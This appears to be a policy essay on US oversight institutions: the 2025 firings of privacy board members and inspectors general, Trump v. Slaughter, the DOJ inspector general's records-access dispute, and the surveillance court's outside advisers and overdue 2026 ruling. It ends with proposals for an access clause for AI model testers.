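On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Felten and LeBlanc, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and received termination notices, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The President also removed the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. All three were Democrats, and the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the orders contained no allegations of wrongdoing by any of them. Around the same time, the President dismissed inspectors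 general across the government.

Williams, the only Republican, remained on the board. Felten and LeBlanc sued in February. Their case raises two questions: whether the board's statute restricts the President's power to remove members, and whether the Constitution would allow such a restriction.

Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the two members on May 21, 2025. He accepted that the statute has no provision on removal but inferred a limit from the board's purpose and design. His opinion in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* described an independent, nonpartisan board of experts charged with analysing the executive branch's conduct. If the President could dismiss members at will, he wrote, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members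 were illegal, judge rules*). His *Order* declared the dismissals void and confirmed LeBlanc as a member until January 29, 2028.

On July 1, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order reinstating the members while the government appealed. They reasoned in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the President can normally remove the senior officers he appoints at will. Congress must use very clear language to change that, and the board's statute contains none. Courts have occasionally inferred protection from removal where Congress wrote nothing, but only for officials who decide cases, such as the members of a commission that ruled on war claims. The board analyses what agencies do and gives advice, but it does not decide cases.

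Felten and LeBlanc objected that their removal would leave the board without a quorum and unable to do the work Congress had assigned it. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments in May 2025 about the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, and had still refused to let dismissed members return while their cases continued. On that view, forcing a president to work with an officer he has removed does more harm than keeping the officer out. This reasoning gives little weight to the fact that the executive branch loses a critic when an oversight board stops working.

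LeBlanc and Felten asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court, and eleven judges took up their petition on July 18. The two members did not return to the board.

In the ordinary appeal, the Justice Department argued that finding a removal restriction in the 2007 rewrite was particularly implausible because Congress had thoroughly revised the statute that year and could easily have added one, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Eleven members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden, cited the same history to argue that Congress had moved the board out of the White House's control and widened its duties to Congress, and that removal at will would undo both reforms, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025).

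The lawmakers better explain why Congress acted in 2007, since it had just seen the White House rewrite a report. The government has the stronger argument on the text. For decades, Congress had used a standard formula for other agencies that allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A court that requires such explicit limits will not find them in this statute. In October 2025 the appeals court took the case off its calendar to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

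### Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Unlike the Board's statute, the FTC's says that the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office. President Trump removed Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

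On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, that anyone who exercises part of it acts on his behalf, and that he can answer to the voters for them only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the Court counted all of this as executive power. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

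Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal. She also noted that independent agencies go back to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator whose capture Richard Olney foresaw. The majority answered that insulating an agency from the President does not insulate it from politics and often makes it more subservient to Congress. Being more subservient to Congress may not be a defect in a board that oversees the executive on Congress's behalf.

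The decision does not cover every office. In a part of the opinion that five justices joined, the Court said that some offices Congress creates may have no executive power. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist the legislature. In a separate case the same day, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's distinct history.

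The privacy board could try to use this opening, since it writes no rules, punishes nobody, cannot issue its own subpoenas, and does much of its work to inform Congress. But it would face considerable obstacles, because its statute places it within the executive branch, it advises the President as well as Congress, and the Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist itself but may not "foist" them on the President. LeBlanc must also win on the statute before the constitutional question matters. The fact that the board decides no cases helps his constitutional argument that it lies outside the executive power, but weakens his statutory argument for a protection from removal that Congress never wrote down.

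The aftermath of *Slaughter* has not been encouraging for dismissed officials. The next day, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). LeBlanc's case was still undecided on November 13, 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the board's members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel of that court had considered removals at two obscure government boards, probably including the privacy board. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

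The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests several procedural tools that Congress could use instead of for-cause removal protections. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party, before an agency may act. The Senate could then restrain the agency by refusing to confirm new members.

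Those tools suit a regulator whose actions Congress wants to slow down. They would backfire on an oversight board, because the President can break its quorum by dismissing two or three members, and the agencies it oversees benefit from its silence. A low quorum is safer for such a board, as is a rule that lets staff publish when seats are empty. Congress could also place the board in the legislative branch, as it does with the Senate Intelligence Committee's designees. The board would then have less standing with the agencies and would need its own right of access.

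*Slaughter* also leaves the job security of expert staff unclear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not explicitly say whether a president may directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads, and that the ruling may affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. An engineer or analyst whom no agency can dismiss today might therefore have less protection than the statutes provide.

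### One member and a staff

The board still operates in a limited way. When the removals took effect, a spokesman told The Record that it retained significant ability to function with its full staff and Williams. It has no quorum, so it cannot adopt findings or recommendations as a board, but under the October 2024 policy its staff can write reports and Williams can release them.

They did so on April 2, 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire. The title pages of PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) label it a staff report and list Williams as the only member. The report largely praised the programme's value, and civil liberties groups questioned whether anyone should rely on the report, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Outsiders had little else to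 check it against, because the surveillance court's 2026 ruling on the programme was 72 days overdue for release in late November, according to Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026).

The favourable verdict does not prove capture, since all five members had called Section 702 valuable in 2023 and Williams had dissented from the majority's proposed limits long before she was the only member. But readers have lost the opposing arguments they had in 2023, when three members argued for court approval and two argued against it, all using the same classified files. The duty to publish minority views has no effect on a board with one member, and that member knows that the President dismissed the other three.

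Under a 2022 executive order that supports a data-transfer agreement with the European Union, the board reviews whether US intelligence agencies follow new privacy safeguards and, each year, how a special court handles complaints. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that the firings were therefore bad for American companies as well as for privacy. European officials rely on those reviews, but the board now cannot vote.

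A victory for LeBlanc would not restore the board's three-member quorum. Felten's term ended in January 2025 and the one-year extension has passed, so a reinstated LeBlanc and Williams would be the only two members. Williams's own term appears to have ended in January 2026. If she too is serving on the extension and nobody replaces her, the board could soon lose the one member its staff need to publish.

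## Inspectors general: the dispute over "all records"

The privacy board cannot adopt findings without a quorum, but an inspector general's office has a single head and a permanent staff of auditors and investigators who can keep working under an acting head. Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments, and since 1978 the law has entitled them to "all records" of the department they oversee. Between 2010 and 2016, the Justice Department and its inspector general disagreed about whether "all" included some of the department's most sensitive files.

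### What an inspector general does

In 1976 Congress created an inspector general for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditing there. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the idea to twelve agencies. A Senate committee reasoned that auditors have a conflict of interest when they answer to the official whose programmes they audit. By July 2026 there were seventy statutory inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The President appoints half, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other half. The Justice Department has had an inspector general since 1988.

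An inspector general reports to the agency's head and to Congress. The head has general supervision but usually cannot stop an audit or investigation. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. Inspectors general hire their own staff, and in the larger departments Congress funds their offices through a separate account, which makes it harder for the department to divert the money. They must post each audit report online within three days of giving the final version to the agency's head, leaving out anything the law forbids them to disclose. In fiscal year 2024 their offices issued 2,042 audit, inspection and evaluation reports, and their investigations led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025).

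The 1978 Act authorized each inspector general to access "all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations, or other material" available to the agency and related to its programmes. Inspectors general can also subpoena outsiders, but the Act requires them to use other means to obtain information from federal agencies. Within their own department, they therefore depend on the access clause and, if an official refuses, on a complaint to the department's head. As with the privacy board, Congress set no penalty for refusal.

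### The FBI's objection

For years the FBI routinely gave the Justice Department's inspector general whatever records the office requested. In 2010 the FBI's lawyers objected to handing over three kinds of material whose disclosure is restricted by other laws: grand jury evidence, wiretapped conversations, and consumer credit information. The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, told Federal News Network that "no law changed." Policy had also stayed the same, and only the FBI's legal position had changed.

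In response, the department's leaders required the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General to approve any release of the disputed records. Either could approve it only after finding that the inspector general's review would help them manage the department. Horowitz (2015) argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee that an inspector general who needs the leadership's permission to see records has lost the independence the Act was meant to provide.

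The dispute also caused delays. According to POGO's *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act*, the Justice Department and other agencies began in 2010 to vet and redact sensitive documents before giving them to inspectors general, who therefore waited longer for them. At the Justice Department, this affected reviews including a follow-up study of the FBI's demands for customer records and a study of the detention of witnesses. In 2011 the department asked its Office of Legal Counsel, which issues authoritative legal advice to the executive branch, to settle the question, but withdrew the request and didn't ask again until May 2014. The office answered fourteen months later, and Congress changed the law seventeen months after that. By then, the department's inspector general had worked under disputed access for about six years.

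### The 2015 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015), which is more than eighty pages long. The office's lawyers first considered how far each secrecy law already allowed disclosure to the inspector general.

The wiretap law lets one investigator share the contents of an intercepted conversation with another when doing so is appropriate to either one's official duties. In 2000 the office had interpreted "official duties" to mean only law enforcement duties. A review of how the FBI conducts criminal investigations would qualify because it helps the department's leaders supervise law enforcement, but a routine financial audit of the FBI would not.

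Grand jury secrecy is similar, except that a government attorney must first judge that disclosure could help with that attorney's own duty to enforce criminal law. The credit law covers information that the FBI obtains through national security letters, which are written demands for customer records issued without a judge's approval. The FBI may share this information only with other federal agencies, and mainly when they need it to approve or conduct a foreign counterintelligence investigation. The inspector general argued that the limit did not apply to an office in the same department. The lawyers replied that the law restricts disclosure to anyone outside the FBI, including the inspector general's office. They accepted that the office could see the information when it reviewed how the FBI ran foreign counterintelligence investigations.

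The inspector general could therefore have the records for most reviews, but the department's own officials would decide which reviews qualified. The lawyers then asked whether the words "all records" overrode the secrecy laws in the remaining cases. They concluded that "all" was not clear enough on its own, relying on two rules of interpretation. Courts do not assume that Congress meant to lift strict protections for private information unless it clearly said so, and a law about one narrow subject normally prevails over a general one. The 1978 Act mentioned neither wiretaps nor grand juries, and it lacked a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law".

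This reasoning is more defensible than its critics allowed. The records concern private people, some of whom never learn that the government has records on them, and an official who wrongly disclosed them could be held in contempt or, for wiretaps, prosecuted. The office also called the inspector general's arguments "substantial". But its solution has a serious flaw, because it bases much of the inspector general's access on how a review helps the department's leaders. An inspector general investigating those leaders would need their subordinates to agree that the investigation was useful.

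Critics came from both parties. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Representative John Conyers, a Democrat, had written jointly to the Office of Legal Counsel before it ruled. The inspector general's office argued that the opinion undermined its independence, in a statement on the day the department released the opinion (DOJ OIG, 2015). The council that represents all inspectors general also protested to Congress, in a letter that described the opinion as sharply curtailing the Justice Department inspector general's authority (CIGIE, 2015). The other inspectors general had reason to worry, because their access rested on the same clause and their agencies could use the same argument.

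### How Congress rewrote the clause

Congress had already tried to solve the problem by putting a provision on the inspector general's access into the department's spending law for fiscal year 2015, but the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this did not override the secrecy laws either. Congress reworded the provision for 2016. The office's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) then advised that the department "may (and must)" disregard the three laws' limits when the inspector general asked for records. The advice covered only the rest of that fiscal year, which ended in September.

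Congress settled the dispute permanently in December 2016 by passing the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. The act gives inspectors general a right to "timely access" to all the materials covered before, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only exception is a law that expressly refers to the inspector general and limits the inspector general's access. This reversed the default under the 2015 opinion, which had required an access clause to clearly override each secrecy law.

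Congress kept some protection for grand jury material. An inspector general outside the Justice Department needs the Attorney General's approval to see it, and the Attorney General has fifteen days to decide. The Attorney General must grant the request unless disclosure would probably cause one of five listed harms, such as exposing a confidential source or interfering with a prosecution. Within thirty days of a refusal, the Attorney General must explain it to congressional committees. The Justice Department's inspector general is exempt from this procedure.

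The 2016 Act also makes obstruction more visible by requiring inspectors general to describe, in their twice-yearly reports, any attempt by their agency to interfere with their independence. These attempts include budget cuts meant to limit their work and significant delays in providing information, and the reports must give the agency's justification. The Act gives inspectors general no new right to publish secrets, so they may be allowed to read a wiretap transcript but not to quote it publicly.

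### The power to stop an investigation

Some department heads can lawfully block an inspector general's review. The Attorney General may prohibit a review that needs sensitive information about matters such as undercover operations, ongoing investigations and serious threats to national security. The purpose must be to prevent disclosure of that information or significant harm to the national interest. The secretaries of defense, the treasury and homeland security have similar powers.

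The 2016 Act strengthened the general right of access but also widened this exception. The department heads could already stop an audit or investigation, and the Act expressly let them deny an inspector general the sensitive information itself. It also gave the Secretary of Energy the power to withhold nuclear weapons secrets and intelligence from that department's inspector general on national security grounds.

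The main safeguard is that Congress learns of each use of these powers, although the public may not. The Secretary of Energy must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general then has thirty days to send Congress a statement. At the Justice Department, the Attorney General must also give written reasons, and the inspector general has thirty days to pass them to congressional committees.

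Known uses of this power are rare. In January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used it, citing law enforcement concerns, to delay publication of the inspector general's finished report on alleged links between the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and crack cocaine dealers. She did not stop an investigation, and the department released the report that July. The FBI's objections from 2010 onwards rested on other laws and so required no such notice. A department may never need its formal veto if it can find another legal argument for withholding records.

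### What the auditors found

Three reviews of FBI surveillance show most clearly why access to raw files matters. Congress ordered the first in a 2005 law, and the inspector general published it in March 2007. It covered the FBI's use of national security letters. Auditors examined 77 investigative files and 293 letters at four field offices. In 17 of the files, they found 22 possible violations of law or policy that the FBI had neither identified nor reported. The FBI had reported only 26 possible violations nationwide for 2003 to 2005. Four offices cannot represent all 56, but finding nearly as many possible violations in 77 files suggests that the FBI's own reporting missed many.

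The auditors also found more than 700 letters in which the FBI asked telephone companies for records by claiming an emergency, often when there was none. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, after the review the department began regular audits of the letters and gave its National Security Division more responsibility for supervising them. The inspector general did this work before the access dispute, when the FBI still shared its records willingly.

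The review of the Carter Page surveillance, published in December 2019, examined a single case in much greater depth. The FBI had wiretapped Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, under four successive orders from the surveillance court. The inspector general's staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people. They found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications for those orders, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals. They also compared two versions of an email and found that an FBI lawyer had altered one to say that Page had not been a source for the CIA. An FBI briefing would probably not have revealed the change. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to open the underlying investigation.

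A single politically charged case could not show whether such errors were common, so the inspector general's auditors chose 29 more applications, from eight field offices, to check each against the file of supporting documents that FBI rules require. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or statements that the files did not adequately support, averaging about 20 per application.

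The auditors checked whether a document backed each statement, but did not judge how much the discrepancies mattered. The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed the same 29 applications, reported 209 errors to the surveillance court, and considered only four of them material. The audit is better evidence of careless record-keeping than of unjustified wiretaps. But the department decided which errors in its own applications were material, and it carried out that check only after the inspector general had examined the files.

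### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". He dismissed all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The Justice Department's inspector general was one of the two who stayed. Agencies then cut off the dismissed officials' access to buildings, devices and networks.

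A president can remove an inspector general without a good reason but must explain the removal to Congress. Congress amended the Act in 2022, after Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term with little reason beyond a loss of confidence. A president must now give Congress thirty days' notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime. In January 2025, Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice or reasons.

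Eight of the dismissed officials sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found it "obvious" that the President had violated the Act but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the President could send Congress the required notice and remove them again a month later, and that losing thirty days of work "is not irreparable harm", the kind of injury that would justify reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reported that she nonetheless thought the plaintiffs had "compelling arguments" for reinstatement.

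The ruling shows that a notice requirement gives an overseer little protection. The requirement gives Congress a month to object, but if the president ignores it, the dismissed official may get only back pay, and much later. Reyes postponed the question of other remedies until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which strengthened the president's power to remove officials in June 2026. By late July, the two sides were preparing to ask her for a final judgment without a trial, according to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

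Another ten inspectors general resigned or lost their jobs during 2025. At the end of that year, 21 of the 38 posts that the President fills were vacant, as were eight others, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026) and *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025*. The dismissals did not cause all of these vacancies. By August 2025 the Treasury had gone more than six years without a permanent inspector general, under presidents of both parties, according to *Inspectors General Vacancies*, a list on a federal website.

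Vacancies do less damage here than at the privacy board. A designated deputy takes over automatically, and the President can instead choose only someone who has recently worked in an inspector general's office. Auditors keep their access to records and their duty to publish. Congress continued to fund the inspector general's office for the foreign aid agency USAID in fiscal year 2026, even after the administration had moved the agency's remaining programmes to the State Department.

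The choice of permanent successors may matter more. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as inspector general for the intelligence agencies. He had been a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office he now oversees. For250more accepts that such appointees may overcome doubts about their independence, but thinks they will need to be open about what they do and do not investigate. Inspectors general also face pressure over money. According to CREW, the White House budget office first cut off and then severely restricted funding for their council, which among other things investigates misconduct by inspectors general. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) criticised staff cuts at inspectors general's offices.

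### Drafting an access clause for AI models

A law that gave government testers "all information" about a frontier model could fail in the same way as the 1978 Act. In 1988 the Office of Legal Counsel decided that a law against disclosing trade secrets held by the Food and Drug Administration overrode the general right of Congress's audit office to information from federal agencies. An agency that held a developer's technical secrets might use this reasoning to withhold them from a testing body. The developer might argue that privacy laws prevent it from handing over users' conversations with its model.

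The access clause of S. 2938, a Senate bill on testing AI models, could borrow the 2016 formula, under which the right of access prevails over any law that does not expressly limit it. The clause should also name the most sensitive materials, such as model weights, training data, internal test results and records of conversations, because the Office of Legal Counsel warned that even "notwithstanding any other provision of law" might not always override a detailed secrecy law. Employees who hand over material under the clause should have legal protection too, since fear of punishment gave Justice Department officials reason to hesitate.

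Someone other than the developer should decide whether a request qualifies. The procedure for grand jury material is a partial model. It allows refusal only on a short list of grounds, sets a fifteen-day deadline and requires a written explanation to Congress. A court could take the Attorney General's place. The same deadline and duty to explain should apply to any national security exception, including when an official relies on another law to withhold material.

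"Records" is also too narrow a word for AI testing. A developer could hand over every document about a model without letting anyone run it. Testers may need to question the model themselves, with its safeguards off and enough computing power, or to examine an unreleased version. The clause should list each of these, even if the developer already allows them, because it could later stop. The FBI routinely handed over the disputed records until its lawyers changed their minds.

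## The US surveillance court: cleared outside advisers and a duty to publish

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may wiretap or search particular targets for foreign intelligence, and it reviews the rules of larger surveillance programmes. For most wiretaps inside the country, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the telephone line or account to be monitored. Under Section 702, which the privacy board has reviewed repeatedly, the court instead approves the programme's limits for up to a year at a time and the agencies then choose the targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The court normally hears only the government, because a target who learned of the hearing would try to avoid surveillance. Companies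 that receive the court's orders can challenge them, but the target cannot appear, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, explains in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*.

The agencies need the court's approval, so a judge can refuse an order if officials will not answer a question. Inspectors general and the privacy board lack this power. The government must also report to the court every compliance failure it identifies, and the court can limit or end an agency's authority, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The Chief Justice chooses the court's eleven members from the federal district judges, for one term of at most seven years. They keep their lifetime judgeships, so a president cannot dismiss them.

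In 2025 the government proposed 257 applications for wiretaps and physical searches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The judges approved 157 as drafted, changed 82, refused 15 in part and refused three entirely. In 2024 they changed or refused, at least in part, 79 of 308, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Some changes are minor, such as a shorter time limit. The figures are still hard to reconcile with the old charge that the court is a rubber stamp, though they do not show what an opposing lawyer would have argued.

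### Advisers instead of a permanent opponent

After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the leading reform bills proposed a permanent special advocate to oppose the government before the court as a full party. *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court* (2024) describes how Congress settled for a weaker role in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The Act lets the judges call on amici curiae ("friends of the court"), cleared outside experts who advise them on particular cases.

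The presiding judges of the court and of the three-judge court that hears its appeals jointly choose at least five people eligible to serve as advisers. They may take suggestions from anyone, including members of the privacy board. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires an adviser to have expertise in privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or another field of legal or technical use to the court, so an engineer can qualify without a law degree. The court, not the agencies it oversees, sets the advisers' pay and can remove them, but the executive branch decides whether each adviser gets a security clearance.

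The judge decides when to call an adviser. If the judge thinks an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", the court must appoint one unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. In any other case it may appoint one, including for technical expertise. Advisers may see the application, earlier rulings and whatever else the court considers relevant to their task. They may see classified material only as far as national security allows, and the government need not give them privileged documents. The judge may also hear from the government without the adviser. The government can appeal the refusal of an application, but an adviser whose argument fails cannot appeal, so the question reaches a higher court only if the court itself refers it.

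Congress changed these rules in April 2024, strengthening the advisers' role in some ways and weakening it in others. The court must now appoint an adviser for each review of Section 702, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. Where practicable, it must choose someone who knows both civil liberties and intelligence collection. But advisers may now address only the specific issues the court identifies, so one who notices an unrelated fault in the files has no clear authority to raise it. Their privacy arguments must also concern Americans and permanent residents, a limit the 2015 law did not have.

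The 2024 law also addressed factual mistakes like the many that the inspector general had found in the Carter Page applications. When the government wants to wiretap an American, the presiding judge must designate a lawyer to write an analysis of the evidence and any serious weaknesses in the application. Clerks must keep transcripts of hearings. Party leaders in Congress and the senior members from both parties on the intelligence and judiciary committees may attend the hearings or send up to two staff each.

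### Who the court appoints

In 2024 the two courts made seven appointments of five people, and they never used the exception that lets them decline to appoint an adviser when they find it inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each person separately even when several work on one case, so advisers took part in at most seven matters. The government submitted 352 applications that year, not counting its Section 702 requests. The law requires the office to publish the number of appointments and the advisers' names every year.

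The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people. Three have technical job titles, one as a digital forensics specialist and two as chief technology officers of companies. They joined in 2018 and 2021, and the two people the judges added in February 2026 are both partners in law firms. The court appointed none of the three technologists as advisers in 2024. That year's advisers were three lawyers from the list and two people who are not on it, W. Kirby Mayo and Steven Lane. Many of the advisers are former government lawyers, as EPIC points out, so they may share some of the agencies' assumptions.

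Some of the court's legal questions are partly technical. To approve a wiretap, a judge must find probable cause that the target uses each "facility" under surveillance. The word's meaning is clear for a home telephone, but on a computer network it might mean one person's account or a server that thousands of people share. In a case filed in December 2018, the court consulted David Kris, a former assistant attorney general, and Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist. Both argued for a narrow meaning, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

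In January 2025, the court relied on the same requirement when it refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The judge had appointed an adviser, but ODNI attributes the refusal only to a lack of probable cause about the facilities, so the adviser's influence is unknown.

### Advice rejected and advice accepted

Two published rulings on Section 702 give better evidence of influence. In 2015 the court appointed Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department lawyer, to comment on the FBI's searches of the collected messages. She argued that the FBI's rules were too loose because they let agents look for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security. Judge Thomas Hogan upheld the rules that November, but he ordered the FBI to report each time its staff looked at an American's information after such a search, so the court began to learn how often this happened.

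The advisers were more successful in 2018. That January, Congress had required the agencies to keep a record of every search term that refers to an American. The FBI recorded its searches but did not mark which ones were about Americans. The advisers argued that this broke the new law, and in October Judge James Boasberg agreed. The government appealed and lost on that point in 2019. The FBI then rewrote its procedures to require staff to mark searches about Americans and write down a justification before reading the messages those searches returned.

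Boasberg might have reached the same result without the advisers, since the statute was fairly clear. But the government had asked him to approve the FBI's existing practice, and no one else would have argued against it.

### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, to maintain a permanent Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises on how changes in technology affect those powers and on techniques that would intrude less on privacy. The Commissioner appoints its members, who may offer advice without being asked, whereas an American adviser has no role until a judge sees a need for advice.

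The panel does not argue against the government in individual cases, so it could supplement a court adviser but not replace one. Its independence is also open to some question. Its first chairman, the statistician Bernard Silverman, had been chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the surveillance warrants that the Commissioner's office reviews. The panel reports each year to the Commissioner, and its published work includes an account of a conference it held in November 2018 on how to measure intrusions on privacy. Such publications help other specialists but do not show whether the panel has changed any warrant decision.

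### The duty to declassify

The USA FREEDOM Act also created a duty to publish every opinion of the court that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, must review each opinion with the Attorney General and make it public to the greatest extent practicable. The law originally set no deadline, but the 2024 amendments require the Director to finish as soon as practicable, and no later than 180 days after the review begins.

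The Director may black out passages, or withhold an entire opinion if necessary to protect national security or intelligence sources and methods. To withhold one, the Director must publish an unclassified statement from the Attorney General summarizing the legal interpretation. The provision in the U.S. Code sets no penalty for late publication and gives no one an express right to sue. It also does not specify who decides whether an interpretation is significant.

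A separate provision requires the Attorney General to send significant opinions to the intelligence and judiciary committees within 45 days. Legislators can read an opinion long before the public, but they are not allowed to quote it.

### The overdue ruling of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702. The ruling was classified, and the accounts of it are second-hand. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the judge found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter the collected messages. According to WIRED's reporting, summarized in *Senators* (2026), these filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. If that is right, the agencies were bypassing some of the record-keeping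 that the advisers won in 2018. The 2024 law would normally have required an adviser in this review too, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether one took part.

The Justice Department gave the ruling to Congress in April, within the 45-day limit. Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702, and on April 30 it extended the programme by 45 days. During the negotiations, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, won agreement from the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, to ask the executive branch to release the ruling within 15 days, according to The Intercept (2026). They wrote on May 1, but the ruling had not been released by May 15, according to Wyden's office.

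Wyden (2026) told colleagues on June 3 that the ruling described serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. He could not describe them openly, so he put a classified letter in the Senate's secure office and urged senators and their cleared staff to read it. Section 702 lapsed later that month. In *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (2026), he blamed the lapse on Cotton, who had blocked a five-week extension that included some transparency measures.

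The surveillance continued after the lapse because the court's approval in March lasts a full year. EPIC calls the order "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive". Congress is considering whether to put the programme back into law, but the public cannot read the ruling.

EPIC asked for the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act on October 7. The Director's office gave the request priority about a week later but then did not answer two enquiries, according to Rijo's account of the complaint. In late October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff asked the Director, Jay Clayton, and the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, to explain the delay by November 6 and name the officials responsible. EPIC sued in the federal district court in Washington on November 24. The ruling still appeared to be secret in early December.

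The length of the delay depends on when the 180 days began. EPIC counts from the date of the ruling, and the government's own public documents describe the period as "within 180 days of issuance". That puts the deadline at September 13, which made the ruling 83 days late on December 5. Under the statute, however, the period runs from the start of the review, and the Director has not announced that date. The text of Cotton and Warner's letter, in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) for April 30, describes the review as already in progress, so the 180 days ended no later than October 27 and the ruling was at least 39 days late on December 5.

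The government had recently released two other important opinions much faster.

| Date of opinion | What the court decided | Release | Days from opinion to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2025 | Refused the FBI's use of a surveillance technique | July 2025 | 154 to 184 |
| March 18, 2025 | Approved Section 702 for a year and noted better FBI compliance | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
| March 17, 2026 | Approved Section 702 for a year, reportedly with serious objections | None by December 5, 2026 | At least 263 |

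### Possible reasons for the delay

The administration does not appear to have publicly explained the delay. When ODNI (2025) released the March 2025 opinion, it said in general terms that such documents are redacted because details of targets, techniques and technology could help adversaries change their behaviour and avoid detection. That concern may be stronger for a ruling about the design of search tools. ODNI's leadership also changed during the review. According to Techdirt's *section 702* page, President Trump named Bill Pulte acting director in June. Clayton had taken over by September.

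Neither explanation accounts for publishing nothing at all. The Director could have released the legal analysis with the technical passages blacked out, as in 2025, or formally withheld the opinion and published the required summary. No such summary seems to have appeared.

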